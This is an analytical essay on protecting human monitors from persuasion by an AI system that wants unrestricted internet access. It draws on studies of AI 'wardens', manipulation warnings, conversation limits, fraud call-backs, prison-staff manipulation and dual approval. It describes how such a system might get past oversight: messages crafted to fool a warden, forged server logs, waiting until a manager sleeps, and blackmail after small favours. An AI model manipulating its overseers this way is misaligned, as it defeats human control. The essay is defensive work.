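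The 65.4% includes some people who would have chosen the worse option without being persuaded, and the study had no group that decided without an AI. Participants also had no training and no instruction to refuse. The technician gives in far less often, so a warden has less to prevent. In the study, the warden cut the odds of success by a factor of about 4.3. If the same factor applied to a technician who gives in to 1% of attempts, her rate would fall to about 0.23%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred independent attempts would fall from 63% to about 21%.

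The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In hiring, the warden tended to flag ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. With the coding assistant, the harm was milder because people usually offered narrower access instead of refusing outright.

Those false alarms matter more the rarer manipulation is. If ten requests in a thousand are harmful, a warden with these success rates prevents three or four bad decisions and spoils about 85 good ones. The warden is then worth having only if a bad decision does at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled good one. That could easily be true of opening an internet connection, but probably not of most of what a monitor approves in a day.

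Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which another AI model took the user's place. One of the 14 scenarios is almost exactly the technician's, with an isolated AI asking its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. Across all the scenarios, a warden reduced the dishonest adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, and the honest adviser's by 14.8 percentage points. The simulated users became more cautious, and they also got better at telling the two kinds of adviser apart. Their *d*′, which measures this ability, rose from about 1.9 to 2.4 in the researchers' adjusted figures.

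The warden didn't have to be as capable as the adviser.

| Warden | Dishonest adviser's success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| As capable as the simulated user | 13.5 |
| In between | 12.8 |
| As capable as the adviser | 10.8 |

This is encouraging for anyone who expects to oversee systems cleverer than the available monitors. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so the result may overstate what a weak warden can do. The warden's explanations mattered to the simulated users, since the adviser succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed warning. Simply telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

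In this comparison the adviser was always its developer's strongest model, so the results don't show whether a warden reduces the advantage of a more persuasive adviser. The adviser's general instructions also didn't mention a warden. An adviser told about one could write messages designed to look harmless to it.

A warden also moves the user's trust from one model to another. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and someone who has relied on a warden for months may start to treat the absence of a warning as approval. Both models in the human experiment were versions of Google's Gemini, but an employer would probably do better to buy the warden from a different developer, so that the two models are less likely to share blind spots.

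### How good the warnings have to be

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found an even larger benefit among 488 people who asked a dishonest AI for advice. Some of them saw its manipulative replies labelled with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no labels.

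But these labels came from the manipulator itself, which had to record its chosen tactic before writing each reply, something no real manipulator would do. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, an AI model's labels matched those of two human readers hardly more often than chance, and the humans agreed with each other only moderately. The 12-point benefit is therefore closer to what a perfect detector could achieve. The experiment included no honest AI, so it can't show how many good suggestions people would have rejected.

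*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) used a real detector and a cartoon dog that barked when the detector found something suspicious. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation, and the chatbot slipped in ten manipulative suggestions.

| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0 |
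| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3 |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7 |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0 |

Only the dismissable warning was reliably better than no protection, but with 30 people in each group, the trial was too small to show which protection is best. The detector gave about four false alarms per person and missed about one of the ten manipulative suggestions.

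Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the ten. The dismissable warning changed people's choices without making them flag more. Perhaps they saw no point in reporting a message that already carried a warning. It may also be possible to protect people who don't recognise manipulation, which would help a monitor who is tired after a long shift.

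Briefing people once, at the start, can do much less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted a random fifth of the products, and 61.2% of shoppers chose a promoted one. The share was 55.5% among shoppers who were briefed and saw "Sponsored" labels.

### Limits on the conversation

An employer can also limit how the system talks to its monitor. Researchers have tried some of these limits on persuasive AI, but the case for the others is inferred from how persuasion seems to work.

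| Limit | Tested against a persuasive AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of about 55 words, 92 seconds apart | Yes | 4.2 points less persuasion |
| Replies half as long | Yes | No detectable change |
| One message instead of a conversation | Yes | About 79% of the effect remained |
| A pause before deciding | Only with an AI that made honest mistakes | Less reliance on wrong advice |
| Checking claims outside the chat | No | – |
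| Ending the conversation | No | – |

The first result is that a slowed AI could only tie with coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear which mattered. The limit also made the AI less informative. Listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned correspondingly less. Such a limit would make a system's reports less useful to a monitor who needs them.

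The second and third trials come from *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Telling the AI to be brief cut its output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 without that instruction, a difference that could be chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the slowed-AI result, because the shorter conversations still contained 17.7 factual claims, compared with 26.2 in the longer ones. Based on the logarithmic curve from the UK experiments, losing that many claims should reduce the effect by less than one point, and the study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points. So a length limit probably has to be severe to do much good.

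Giving people time to think has had mixed results. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced ten-second pause made people with high trust in an AI less likely to follow its wrong answers. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide and, if anything, relied more on wrong advice. How the technician uses the time may matter more than how much of it she has. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an interface that holds back the AI's suggestion for 30 seconds so people can form their own view first. Before reading the system's message, the technician could similarly write down what would justify opening the connection.

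Nobody seems to have tested whether checking claims outside the chat protects against a persuasive AI. Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants recommend it, because GPT-4 defended its answers when the consultants questioned it directly. The reasoning is sound as long as the AI can't alter what the monitor checks. If it can write to the backup server's logs, for example, she learns little by looking at the server herself.

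The right to stop is also untested. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people in a real campaign could leave sooner than their participants did. But people don't always use that freedom, as some gatekeepers in the AI-box game showed by staying too long. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings might encourage people to stay by making a manipulative conversation feel safe. If the chat closed automatically after one refusal, the monitor wouldn't have to decide to leave. But this would also cut off any real news about the backup, so the system would need another way to report faults, such as a fixed list of error codes.

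### Firms that expect to be deceived

Companies already face persuaders who need to succeed only once. In a common fraud, someone posing as a supplier emails the accounts department with new bank details. *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook*, from the Association for Financial Professionals, describes an organisation that sent three payments totalling $150,000 after what looked like a routine request from a trusted supplier. The usual defence is a call-back, in which an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file.

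A call-back works by moving the decision to a channel the fraudster doesn't control. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes a person who got an urgent payment request from their boss while the boss was sitting beside them. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong, who at first suspected that an email was fraudulent, joined a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The employee checked, but through a channel the fraudsters had supplied.

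Little outcome data exists on call-backs. Industry surveys mostly count attacks, and firms that make the calls carefully probably differ in other ways from firms that don't, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the calls. The technician's rule also has to cover nights when her manager doesn't answer. If she can then decide alone, the system can avoid the check by waiting until he is asleep.

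The evidence for hardware security keys is much better. A key is a small device that proves a user's identity to a website, and its reply is valid only for that site's real address. If a phishing email fools someone into typing their password into a fake page, the attacker still gets nothing usable from the key. In research that Google published in 2019, keys stopped all the phishing attacks in the study. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, presumably because a persuaded person can pass on a code.

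In 2022 the same kind of phishing message reached employees of two technology companies, Cloudflare and Twilio. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in because the company also required a physical security key to log in. The attackers did get into Twilio's systems. This comparison of two companies isn't an experiment, but at Cloudflare the attack failed even though the message had clearly persuaded employees.

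The closest equivalent for the technician would be a connection that she can't open even if the system persuades her to. Being more persuasive would then not help the system with her, but it might help with whoever can restore her access. In 2023 the login company Okta warned that attackers were phoning IT help desks and talking staff into resetting the extra login protections on powerful accounts.

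### Rotation and the manipulation of prison staff

Prison officers spend years with people who have reason to manipulate them. In *The Society of Captives* (1958), Gresham Sykes described how guards in a New Jersey prison came to overlook small offences out of friendship, or in return for a quiet shift. *Games Criminals Play* (1981), a training book by Bud Allen and Diana Bosta, describes a more deliberate process in which a prisoner gets an officer to grant a trivial favour, then a larger one. Finally, the prisoner threatens to report the officer for the earlier favours, and so no longer needs to be persuasive.

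Robert Worley and colleagues (2003) interviewed 32 prisoners in the southern United States who had formed forbidden relationships with staff. Some wanted affection, and others wanted money or smuggled goods. Since the study included only prisoners who had succeeded, it can't show how often such attempts fail or whether training prevents them. But the pattern suggests an easy safeguard, which is to let monitors report a small lapse without punishment. A technician who once ran a script she shouldn't have would then be much harder to blackmail, because she could safely report it herself.

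Staff rotation is meant to prevent such relationships. Klaus Abbink (2004) tested it in a laboratory bribery game where officials met either the same partner in every round or a new one each time. Rotation cut bribes by about half. Bribery depends on trusting someone to return a favour, so the result applies better to influence built up slowly than to an argument made in a single night.

Rotation also gives the system more people to try to persuade. If one technician in a hundred always gives in to persuasion, a company that keeps the same technician on the job has a 1% chance of employing such a person, while a company that rotates through fifty has about a 39% chance of employing at least one. Testing people before adding them to the rota would help.

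### A second approver

Armed forces don't let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon, and many firms require two people to approve a large payment. If a system has a 5% chance of persuading any one approver, and two approvers fail independently, it has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, chance of persuading both.

Approvers who read the same message aren't independent. With *p* as the chance that each one fails and *r* as the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

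*p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 5% and *r* at 0.3, this is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%. That is a third of the risk with one approver, but nearly seven times the risk with two independent ones. Across 100 separate attempts, the system would have about an 82% chance of at least one success, compared with 22% if the approvers were independent.

The correlation can arise even if the approvers decide without talking to each other. Suppose that on one night in ten the system has a strong story that persuades 41% of approvers, and that on other nights it persuades only 1%. On average it persuades 5%, and the correlation between two approvers' decisions is 0.3, because the same forged log misleads both on the same night and neither has the fact that would expose it.

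This also affects what a better persuader gains. If its strong story persuaded 80% of approvers instead of 41%, the risk would rise from 5% to 8.9% with one approver and from 1.7% to 6.4% with two. The second approver would then prevent less than a third of the failures, compared with two-thirds before. In this example, a better persuader gains slightly more with two approvers than with one.

Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied second checks by watching 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses nearly always made the required double checks, but the second nurse usually already knew the first one's answer. These checks prevented no more errors than one nurse checking alone. Nobody was trying to deceive the nurses, but two approvers who discuss an AI's message before deciding could easily fall into the same habit.

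A second approver is more useful if they have different information from the first. For example, the technician could read the system's message while a colleague, who never sees it, checks only the state of the backup server. A persuader would then need both a good story and a way to make the server look broken. A warden that reads the same chat as the user has some of the weakness of a second human reading that chat, although different things may fool the warden.

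Two approvals also take longer than one. A colleague may need half an hour to wake up and log in at four in the morning, and if the backup really is failing, the records may be gone by then. An employer can avoid much of that risk by removing the reason for the request, for example with an automatic second copy that needs no internet connection.
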